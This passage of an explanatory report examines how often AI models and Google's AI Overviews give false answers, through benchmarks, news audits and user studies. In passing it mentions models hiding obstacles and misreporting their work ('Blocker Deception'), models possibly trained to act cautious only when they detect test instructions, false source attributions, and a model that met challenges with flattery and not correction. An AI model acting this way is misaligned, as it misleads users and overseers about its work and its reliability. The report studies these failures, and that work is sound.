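| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1 | 50% | 15% | about 8% | 42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 1.1 | 48% | 4% | about 2% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 58% | 11% | about 5% | 54 |
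| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | 67 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of a model that became more accurate but kept guessing when it lacked the answer. Its share of correct answers was about 20 percentage points higher than GPT-5's, and it gave fewer wrong answers overall. But it declined or partly answered only about 3% of all questions, and its hallucination rate was even higher than GPT-5's.

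GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, nearly halved the rate, and its share of correct answers was four percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon was five points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model of similar size, and 13 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra, but its hallucination rate was only 15%. Argon and GPT-6 Astra had almost the same Net Score, at 42 and 43, because the index weighs right and wrong answers equally. If it subtracted three points for each wrong answer, Argon would score about 27 and GPT-6 Astra about 6. With no penalty, GPT-6 Astra would lead by 63 to 50. A buyer who looks only at the Net Score would miss that Argon gives fewer right answers than GPT-6 Astra but also fewer wrong ones.

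Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, mainly because it answers more questions correctly. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer a little over half the time, about as often as Claude 4.1 Opus, an earlier leader, did a year before. Of the 62 points between the two models' scores, about 43 come from more right answers and 19 from fewer wrong ones. Fable's high rate of wrong answers on the remaining questions is probably due in part to the arithmetic effect described above, since a model that answers 79% of the questions correctly has few left to decline. Still, users can't rely on it to decline when they ask about something obscure.

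A low rate on its own is a poor reason to choose a model. Small changes in the set-up can change the rate a lot. Argon's fell from 15% to 4% when the questions changed, and Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high reasoning effort but 4% at medium. A low rate also doesn't mean that a model is knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current page, 8%, but is too small to store many facts.

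### What developers measure for themselves

Developers' own measurements can show much lower error rates. OpenAI found major factual errors in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses to prompts from ChatGPT traffic, while GPT-5 at high effort answered about 49% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly.

Both figures can be correct. The ChatGPT prompts were ordinary requests, and the model could search the web. AA-Omniscience uses questions that only an expert could answer, and the model has to rely on memory. OpenAI's measure is much closer to what someone will experience when using ChatGPT with search to plan a holiday. AA-Omniscience is a better guide to what happens when the search finds nothing or does not run.

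OpenAI chooses the prompts and grading method for its own measure and decides whether to publish the result. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the prompts come from private conversations. Artificial Analysis tests competing models on the same questions and publishes results that the developers may not like.

A model can make far fewer errors by knowing more, without becoming any more willing to say "I don't know", so results from the two kinds of measurement can seem to conflict when they are compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol had a 92% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but in OpenAI's own test it made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, another OpenAI model.

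OpenAI also tests for problems that a quiz cannot reveal, such as the undisclosed search failures mentioned earlier. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception", which covers models that don't mention an obstacle to their work. These problems matter more as people give models whole tasks, because a model may then make false statements about its work rather than about the world.

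*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind test of consistency, gave 18 models 544 easy prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across a family. Most of the remaining errors came from misreading images, so the test is weak evidence about invented facts. It does show that a low error rate per question can leave a high chance of failure for someone who needs every answer to be right.

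Artificial Analysis now also runs Harvey LAB-AA, a test of 120 private legal tasks that is closer to professional work. Graders check each piece of work against the documents supplied with the task. If they find a material hallucination, they give the work no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. The test can therefore catch departures from the supplied documents, while AA-Omniscience cannot because it supplies none.

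### Did the test cause the improvement?

Developers have a reason to care about the score. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its main ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, with version 4.0 in January 2026. Kalai and colleagues had recommended something close to this, adding a penalty for wrong answers to tests that developers already followed.

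In the current Intelligence Index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and the "non-hallucination rate", which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, counts for 5%. At those weights, OpenAI's reduction in hallucination rate from 92% to 51% would add about two points, enough to change the order at the top, where one point separated Claude Opus 5.5 from GPT-6 Astra in October. Artificial Analysis attributed part of Gemini 4 Argon's 23-point gain over its predecessor on the index to fewer hallucinations. The headline of Martindale (2026), *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, called Carbon the model "least likely to hallucinate".

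The size of the incentive depends on how much a model already knows, sometimes in ways that Artificial Analysis presumably didn't intend. Per hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 9. If it declined one of the 12 instead, its Intelligence Index would rise by about 0.24 points, slightly more than the 0.21 or so it would gain by getting that question right. If it correctly answered a question that it now declines, its index would fall by about 0.04, because its hallucination rate would go up.

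Other parts of the ranking penalise confabulation less. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, counts for 15% of the Intelligence Index, three times as much as the non-hallucination rate. Its graders are told to judge citations on whether they are "present, specific, and well-formed", not on whether the source's contents can be confirmed. An invented reference that looked right could pass that check, although graders might still mark down the claim it supports for other reasons.

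The timing is only weak evidence that the test caused the improvement. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose after the test launched, from 81% for GPT-5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and fell only with GPT-6 Astra, about ten months after the launch. (The effort settings differ, so part of the increase may not be real.) Training can take many months, so a delay is not surprising, but a developer responding to the score would not normally release a worse model in between.

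Google's results fit the story better. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 26%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times that, so around 80% or higher. Ten months later, Argon had a rate of 15% on the same version of the test. The loss of accuracy also suggests that Google chose to make the model more cautious, since developers rarely accept a lower accuracy score by accident. But customer complaints or Google's own research could have prompted that choice, and Artificial Analysis's write-up does not explain what changed in training.

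Research on guessing may have led both to the test and to more cautious models, so developers might have trained such models even if Artificial Analysis had never published a score. OpenAI's researchers published their argument about guessing in September 2025, and Jackson and colleagues cite it as a reason for creating the test. By then or soon after, several groups had shown that rewarding models for abstaining could sharply reduce wrong answers.

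Most of the rise in the Net Score doesn't need this kind of explanation. Models now answer far more of the questions correctly, and developers would have pursued that for other reasons. Jackson and colleagues also used the failures of 2025 models to make the question set hard, which may explain part of the early difficulty, since later models may not have the same gaps.

The test probably made caution more valuable to developers, because it gave them a number to advertise and a few points on a prominent ranking. It is much less likely to have started the change. If published scores were driving developers to compete on hallucination, we would expect the leading models' hallucination rates to all converge on a low figure. But in late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%, against 11% for Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence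 Index* (2026), which announced the results for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, praised the model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience in its key takeaways.

A buyer who wanted the lowest rate also could not simply switch, because Google was offering Argon and Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis published its results for them.

### Too much caution, and training to the test

A model can reduce its hallucination rate by declining questions it could have answered. On version 1.1, Argon gave wrong answers to about 2% of the questions, but it left about half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. It could surely have got some of those right, since an older Google model had scored higher on accuracy. But some of the older model's extra right answers would have been lucky guesses, and losing those does little harm.

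How much harm excessive caution does depends on whether the model can search for answers. Jackson and colleagues think that models with little knowledge and a low hallucination rate may suit systems with search tools, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku, for example, got only 16% of the questions right but was comparatively good at declining to answer when it didn't know. In a product without search, the same caution would leave most users without an answer.

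Developers could also train a model on the test questions. Artificial Analysis guards against this by keeping most of the questions private, and when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main ranking in September, it gave more weight to private test sets "to prevent gaming". On the results page for version 1.1, scores on public and private questions are almost identical across 86 models, with a correlation of 0.991. But the company had adjusted the new public set to give the same results as the private one, so a gap that opened up later, as developers trained on the public questions, would be more informative. The company also has to send the private questions to a developer's servers to test a proprietary model, so they are not secret from everyone.

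Developers could game the test even though its questions are private. The instructions are public, and they tell the model to give just the answer and to admit when it doesn't know. Developers could train a model to abstain when it sees instructions like these, without changing its ordinary behaviour. This could also happen unintentionally, since the experiment by Kalai and colleagues with stated penalties showed that models already behave differently when warned about wrong answers.

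Few people who ask a chatbot about a medicine or a tax rule add that they would rather have no answer than a wrong one. To measure how often a model guesses when users don't say this, Artificial Analysis could run the same private questions again without the warning and publish both rates.

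## Google's AI Overviews and news answers: how often they are wrong

AA-Omniscience tests what models can answer from memory, but many people get AI answers from products that search the web first. The most widely used is probably Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many search results pages. Google's Gemini model writes them from retrieved web pages, and most link to those pages. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), they reach more than 2 billion people, some of whom may not realise that a machine wrote the answer.

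### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, to measure the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. The newspaper published the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald reprinted the article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

Oumi ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions through Google twice, in October 2025 and in February 2026, after Google had upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. An OpenAI model compared each Overview with the known answer. Oumi's model, HallOumi++, then checked whether the text each Overview cited supported every claim the Overview made.

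The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of those correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these figures gives the approximate share of all Overviews in each group:

| | October 2025 (Gemini 2) | February 2026 (Gemini 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
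| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

Wrong answers fell by six percentage points, but answers that were both correct and fully supported fell by about 14.

### Why accuracy rose while support fell

Oumi counted an Overview as correct if it answered the question correctly, but as fully supported only if the linked pages backed everything it stated. For example, when asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, an Overview might give the right year, 1986, and add a detail about the building that none of the linked pages mention. Oumi would count that answer as correct but not fully supported. The extra detail might be false, so the share of Overviews with no errors could be well below 91%.

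Longer answers could therefore explain the whole change. Xu and colleagues split thousands of Overviews into separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of being unsupported, 37% of four-claim answers and 56% of seven-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim, the same two figures that Oumi found. Oumi doesn't report whether the Overviews got longer, so this is only one possible explanation.

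Another possible explanation is that Gemini 3 learned more in training and relies less on the pages it links to. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and graded the Overviews against criteria written by physicians. They found no relationship between how well the links supported an Overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews with no links scored about as well as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mainly from what it learned in training, or that the system may write the answer first and then find links for it. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

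Oumi's method may also overstate how often the cited pages fail to support the claims. HallOumi++ compared claims with the passages that the links pointed to, so it could mark a claim as unsupported even if the evidence was further down the same page. By this method, a third of all claims lacked support in February. Xu and colleagues checked claims against the full text of the cited pages and found 11% unsupported, though they also used different questions and a different checking model. In most of those cases, the cited pages didn't address the claim, and the pages contradicted only 2.7% of all claims.

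The checking model can make mistakes too. When Agnoli and colleagues tested the public version of HallOumi on 100 statements, it judged 54% of them supported, while humans judged 67% supported. Oumi used a newer version and reports few errors, but its published example of a hand check covers only 25 Overviews. The fall in support between the two rounds is more trustworthy than either round's figure, because Oumi used the same method both times.

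An AI Overview can link to a reliable source and still give a wrong answer. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google answered that there was no record of his induction, although it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him as a member.

### Google's objections

Google said the study had "serious holes". One of its complaints was that SimpleQA contains errors. Such errors matter more as accuracy rises. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for up to two of the nine percentage points of error in February. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA Verified, Google's smaller, fact-checked version, are within about three points of their SimpleQA scores. Mistakes in the reference answers also can't easily explain the improvement between rounds, since the questions were the same.

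Google's other complaint, that the test "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google", is stronger. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, which pushes the error rate up. OpenAI also designed the test for models without internet access, and web search makes many of the questions much easier. In Google's own testing, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search.

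Real searches could also be harder than SimpleQA in some respects. Every SimpleQA question has one short, settled answer, but many health questions do not. For 2,065 of the health questions Agnoli and colleagues used, physicians had listed inaccurate or potentially harmful claims that an answer should avoid. Google's Overviews made at least one of these claims in 22% of cases. A typical search is probably easier than either test, but neither test measures how much easier.

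### From a test score to errors per hour

The most widely repeated figure from the study was that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million.

This calculation assumes that every search produces an Overview, but only 13.7% of the 55,393 trending searches that Xu and colleagues ran in March and April 2026 did. At that rate, Google would show about 78 million Overviews an hour. That would mean about 7 million errors an hour if 9% were wrong, or about 800,000 if 1% were. Trending searches are not typical, since half of those in the sample were about sport. Overviews appeared for 65% of searches phrased as questions but for under 10% of the rest, so the true number of Overviews depends heavily on how people phrase their searches.

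These totals are large mainly because Google handles so many searches. They don't measure how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, or whether the reader would have done better without the Overview. As The Decoder notes, Oumi did not score ordinary search results for comparison. In the Marley case, the Overview gave the wrong year, 1987, and one of the pages it linked to, a Wikipedia article, gave both 1986 and 1987. Someone who skipped the Overview and read that article could have made the same mistake.

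Other studies only partly compare AI answers with ordinary search. Xu and colleagues found that the sites Overviews cite are on average more credible than those on the first page of results. On health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages were slightly worse than the top five results on four of six quality measures. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that people gained roughly as much political knowledge from chatbots as from searching the internet themselves.

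### The EBU and BBC study of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of how chatbots answer questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Journalists from the broadcasters graded the 2,709 answers as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of several criteria.

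At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers. This measure is much broader than a confabulation rate because it includes missing context and opinions presented as facts. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

Gemini accounts for much of the overall rate of sourcing issues. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. All four assistants had significant accuracy issues in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

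The wording of the questions may have contributed to Gemini's result. Each question began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Gemini often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" and then linked to other sites or to nothing. The journalists found unsupported or uncheckable attributions in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other chatbot's. The EBU suggests that Gemini followed the request only in its wording. The attributions were still false, but they might be much less common when nobody asks for a particular source.

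The 20% figure for accuracy also combines different faults, including invention. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity attributed quotes to a trade union and the city council, but the journalists could not find those quotes anywhere. Of the answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with them, though that share includes real quotes that a chatbot had altered or attributed to the wrong person.

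Other answers were out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. The models hadn't invented the claim, which had been true until April. A more recent source could fix some such errors, but not Copilot's, since it already had the date of his death.

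An answer can also be true but poorly sourced. Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT was correct that President Trump decided to rename the Gulf of Mexico, but its nine listed sources included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. An irrelevant source like this wastes the time of anyone who checks it, but it doesn't mislead readers about the renaming. The EBU doesn't break down the 20% by type of fault, so the share of answers with invented facts is unknown.

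Chatbots also almost never declined to answer, refusing only 17 of 3,113 questions, a total that includes extra questions from individual broadcasters. For a fast-moving story, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, "I don't know" or "reports differ" would often have been a better answer. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

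### Whether news answers have improved

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU compared the BBC's results from the two rounds. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% (of 362 answers) to 37% (of 237), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be due to chance with samples of this size.

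Most of the gain in accuracy came from Gemini, whose error rate fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT did not improve, which is unsurprising because it ran on the same model, GPT-4o, both times. The BBC also switched from paid or business versions of some products to free ones and changed parts of its method, so the comparison is only a rough guide to progress.

All of these products are now well over a year old, and current models are much more capable, but newer tests still find frequent errors in news answers. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, published before the November 2026 US midterm elections, reports at least one verifiable factual error in about 30% of responses. Forum AI counts any wrong date or number, while the EBU's 20% covers only significant problems, so the higher figure doesn't show that chatbots got worse after the EBU study. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through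 AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, which found large differences between regions and poor results when the question itself was flawed.

### Answers that change from day to day

Most of these tests ask each question only once, so they can't show whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its fact checkers graded the answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

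Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that many answers were accurate and that no model repeated the central false claims that circulate about the more sensitive topics. The most consequential errors involved rules that had changed or that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Several models presented the rules for one nation as if they applied throughout the UK, which could mislead someone about their rights or benefits. Full Fact also found a few clear inconsistencies, including a model that stopped giving a coherent answer.

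The ODI, a British research institute, also reports high levels of inconsistency in models' answers to questions about public services. Google's Overviews can change within seconds, so one person may get a right answer and another a wrong one from the same search.

If a chatbot has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly on any given day, and the days are independent, its chance of answering it correctly all seven days of a week is only about 48%. When answers change from day to day, errors are also harder to report, because a developer who repeats the question may get a correct answer and see nothing to fix.

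### Foreign propaganda: chatbots against search engines

Unlike Oumi, the American broadcaster NPR compared AI answers with ordinary search results. Its partner NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026.

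According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did. NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. This was generous to search, because a page could pass with one good link among several bad ones, and the user would still have had to pick the good one.

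The AI summaries on search pages did worse than both. Google's debunked the false stories most of the time, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not. The summaries may have done worse because they are short and have less room to examine a claim, though NPR did not test this. Errors in AI Overviews therefore don't show that chatbots are equally bad, or that the ordinary links below the summaries are always safer.

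Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that some answers counted as failures still gave useful context. After NPR contacted the companies, Google said it had updated some responses, and Bing no longer produced a summary for the failed searches that NPR had shared with Microsoft. These changes address the errors that journalists found, but they don't show that similar questions now get better answers.

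Publishing a correction doesn't always fix chatbots' answers either. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, and several gave misinformation both before and after it published its fact checks.

### What a random sample of real conversations would show

These studies show that web search has not eliminated false answers, which are still common on some subjects, especially developing news and detailed health questions. They can't be used to estimate the error rate in ordinary use, because in each one someone chose the questions. OpenAI picked facts that models got wrong, NewsGuard picked successful propaganda, and the broadcasters picked major news stories. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are the closest to real behaviour, but only 278 of them were about health.

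A chatbot's overall error rate depends on what people ask as well as on how often it gets each kind of question wrong. Suppose it gets 1% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones wrong. If 10% of its users' questions are hard, it is wrong 2.9% of the time. If 40% are hard, it is wrong 8.6% of the time. Published tests help estimate the error rates for different kinds of question, but only the developers have good data on how often users ask each kind.

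OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT conversations come closest to filling this gap, but they are not independent. An outside auditor could randomly sample conversations from a developer's records, with personal details removed, and have experts check them. If about 5% of answers contained a serious error, roughly 1,800 conversations would be enough to estimate that rate to within one percentage point.

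The sample would also include things that ready-made test questions leave out, such as long conversations, uploaded documents and users who push back. It would show which subjects produce the most errors and how often users seemed to notice. It would be much less useful for finding rare but dangerous mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 could seriously injure someone, a sample of 1,800 would most likely contain none, so auditors would need to look at many more conversations about subjects such as medicines. They would also usually have to ask users whether they acted on a false answer, because most of what happens next is not in the chat.

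## Whether users notice false answers and turn away

Developers should lose customers over false answers if people notice the errors and can easily switch to another source. The legal scholar Zhang (2024) argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that both conditions mostly hold, so governments should be slow to regulate what chatbots say. Zhang points out that chatbots compete with search engines, newspapers and television as well as with one another.

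Rival chatbots matter because users can switch easily. A ChatGPT user who tries Claude or Gemini loses very little, whereas someone who leaves a social network loses touch with the people on it. Search engines are also easy to switch between, and Zhang cites a study in which half of 14.2 million users switched engines mid-session at least once. Even two or three rivals may be enough to make firms compete for users, since a firm that has already paid to build a model gains from nearly every extra customer.

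Other sources matter because they let users catch errors. Zhang accepts that many people are careless, but thinks developers will improve their products as long as some users are critical. One objection is that people will stop checking once chatbots are usually right. Zhang replies that loyalty to a good product does no harm, because critical customers will leave if it gets worse.

That reply assumes that critical customers can tell when a chatbot gets worse. Zhang thinks differences between chatbots are easier to see than differences between search rankings. This is plausible for clumsy writing, but much less so for a wrong date in a well-written paragraph.

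### Monopoly and defaults

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute doubts that users can discipline the largest firms. In Project Syndicate's *Monopolies Are to Blame for Generative AI's Hallucinations*, which the Taipei Times (2024) also published, von Thun notes that Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide, so it could put AI Overviews above its ordinary links in May 2024 with little fear of losing users. Von Thun calls Google "too big to care", a phrase borrowed from Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission.

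Zhang's argument is weaker when AI answers appear by default, because users haven't chosen to get them. People who use ChatGPT have decided to ask a chatbot, but people who search Google may get an AI answer without asking for one. To avoid these answers, they have to scroll past them every time or switch search engines, and they may otherwise like Google.

Market power can explain why a firm keeps its users after releasing an unreliable product, but it doesn't explain confabulation itself well, despite the article's title. Several strong firms compete to sell chatbots, so if monopoly were the main cause, their models should have done better. Yet some of their leading models still guess often on AA-Omniscience. A simpler explanation is that competition rewards only the qualities customers can see.

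### Noticing a false answer

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether web search helps people spot false answers. The researchers showed each of 560 Americans nine general-knowledge questions with answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. A third of the answers were true. They had instructed the models to put a small falsehood in another third and a large one in the rest.

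One group saw only the answers. Another also saw Google's top three results, and a third ran a search for each question. All participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5, then rated the model on measures such as its reliability and their willingness to use it again.

| | True answers | Small falsehoods | Large falsehoods | The model overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
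| Google results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Participants searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

Search helped, but not much. About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, yet people who had the results still rated small falsehoods above the midpoint of the scale.

The last column somewhat supports the idea that users punish errors, since people who could see the mistakes thought less of the model. It also suggests that developers may have an incentive not to make checking easy, because doing so could make their product look worse. This might not happen with a real product. Two thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, and people who searched gave true answers higher ratings, so searching might improve the reputation of a model that is usually right.

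Warnings are easier to provide than search results but have a smaller effect. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people true and false answers from GPT-3.5, and half of them also saw a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The warning lowered the average rating of small falsehoods from 3.29 to 3.13 and of large ones from 2.56 to 2.30. Ratings of true answers barely changed, so the warning didn't make people suspicious of everything. It led them to click "dislike" more often but had no clear effect on how often they chose to share an answer.

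Both experiments asked people to judge accuracy, which ordinary chatbots don't do. People who are just trying to finish a task probably notice less.

Many models now show their reasoning or explain their answers, which might help users find mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on 125 high-school graduates. Each saw DeepSeek R1's answers to eight hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

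| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

(The last column follows from the precision and recall figures that Palod and colleagues report.)

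Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. But the effect on wrong answers is weak. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of five or six percentage points could easily be due to chance. The study shows more clearly that people often miss wrong answers, since they accepted almost half of them even when given arguments on both sides.

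Users who suspect an error may not stay suspicious. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged answers they thought were wrong. The model often responded with more persuasion, including flattery, instead of a correction.

### Who checks, and when

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found no sign that people were more likely to check a chatbot's answer when it was wrong, which is when checking would help the market most. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1 that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. A button beside the chatbot opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited.

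Checking was mostly a habit. The study found that 82 people visited at least one ordinary website for each of the six questions, while 63 never visited one. Whether the chatbot was wrong had no detectable effect on whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Participants were more likely to check when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but they were poor at judging which questions those were, and the same suspicion led them to reject correct answers.

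Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, perhaps because Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which websites are confusing or contradict each other. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot named a species of mosquito. Many websites call mosquitoes the deadliest animal, so a quick search could seem to confirm the mistake.

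People who consulted other AI tools got more answers right, which fits Zhang's view that rival chatbots can expose each other's errors. But a given person was no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more, so the difference may come from the kind of person who asks several chatbots rather than from the extra answers.

Some participants got a version of the chatbot with a warm tone and emojis, and they agreed with its wrong answers more often. Only seven of the 199 mentioned tone when asked how they had decided what to trust.

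The experiment probably overstates how much people check, because participants knew the extension was recording their visits, had a search button in front of them, and earned a small bonus for accuracy.

When participants did check, only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited came from the chatbot's own links. Survey evidence also suggests that many people ignore links. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a nationally representative British survey by Ipsos for AOP, a publishers' association. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's conversational AI Mode. These are stated intentions, and actual clicks could be rarer. AOP has an interest in the result because its members lose money when people don't click.

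Fewer clicks could eventually weaken the sources that Zhang relies on to expose errors. Reeves reports that visits from other sites to leading British publishers fell by an average of 7.1% in the first half of 2025. Harvard's JOLT Digest reports a decline of almost 34.5% for publishers, so the size of the loss is unclear.

### Why people keep asking

Many people know that chatbots make mistakes and use them anyway. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes Northwestern University researchers' interviews with 20 people who get news from AI tools. All 20 preferred asking AI to going directly to a news publisher. They liked getting a short answer without advertisements or paywalls, and thought this was worth some loss of accuracy. A separate study of 53 people found similar preferences. Both samples are too small to show how common these views are, but the findings help explain why some people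 keep using chatbots they know make errors.

Some of the 20 looked for familiar names such as CNN among the citations and trusted the answer without opening the link. This is risky because AI answers often cite pages that don't support everything in the answer.

Still, not checking can be sensible. Suppose that checking an answer takes two minutes and always reveals any error. If 9% of answers are wrong, a user who checks everything spends about 22 minutes for each error found. If 1% are wrong, each error takes more than three hours to find. A wrong release date for a film would probably matter less than the time spent finding the error. The people interviewed seemed to understand this, and said they still went to authoritative outlets for important stories.

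The same arithmetic is a problem for Zhang's argument. As models improve, users have less reason to check, so a larger share of the remaining errors will probably go unnoticed. The calculation also includes only the user's own effort and losses, so users may check too little when a false answer would hurt someone else.

### Do users prefer a confident falsehood?

Users who recognise a falsehood and still prefer it to an honest "I don't know" would be a harder problem for the market. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) tested this in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, using pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events it had no information on. In each pair, one answer said ChatGPT might not have the information, and the other gave false information. The researchers told participants that one answer in each pair was false, then asked which they preferred.

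The paper covers four experiments with 300 participants in total. In one version, 71 people made five choices each and chose the falsehood 69.6% of the time. In another, 80 people also had to judge whether a sentence from their chosen answer was true, and wait 30 seconds if they judged wrongly. They still chose the falsehood 68% of the time.

This surprising result deserves some suspicion. Participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who earned 50 cents each and lost nothing by choosing a false answer. They may have picked whichever answer looked more complete. When asked directly, they rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted it didn't know.

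The data also have some oddities. In the version with the 30-second delay, people with a bachelor's degree chose the falsehood 76% of the time, compared with 16% for those with postgraduate education and 10% for those who had only finished high school. The last two groups were tiny, but a gap that large is hard to explain. In the paper's breakdown by gender, the labels for the 71-person experiment are reversed, which would make the honest answer the favourite. This is probably a mistake, since the text, the abstract and the 80-person experiment all indicate the opposite.

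Two other experiments in the same paper compared ordinary ChatGPT answers with versions that marked each statement as true or false. The unmarked version was preferred by 60% of participants when they only had to choose, but by 51%, which is no clear preference, when they also had to judge a sentence. People may care more about accuracy when they have to use the answer. But the marked version crossed out false statements in grey and put true ones in bold, underlined text, and some participants found the plain version neater.

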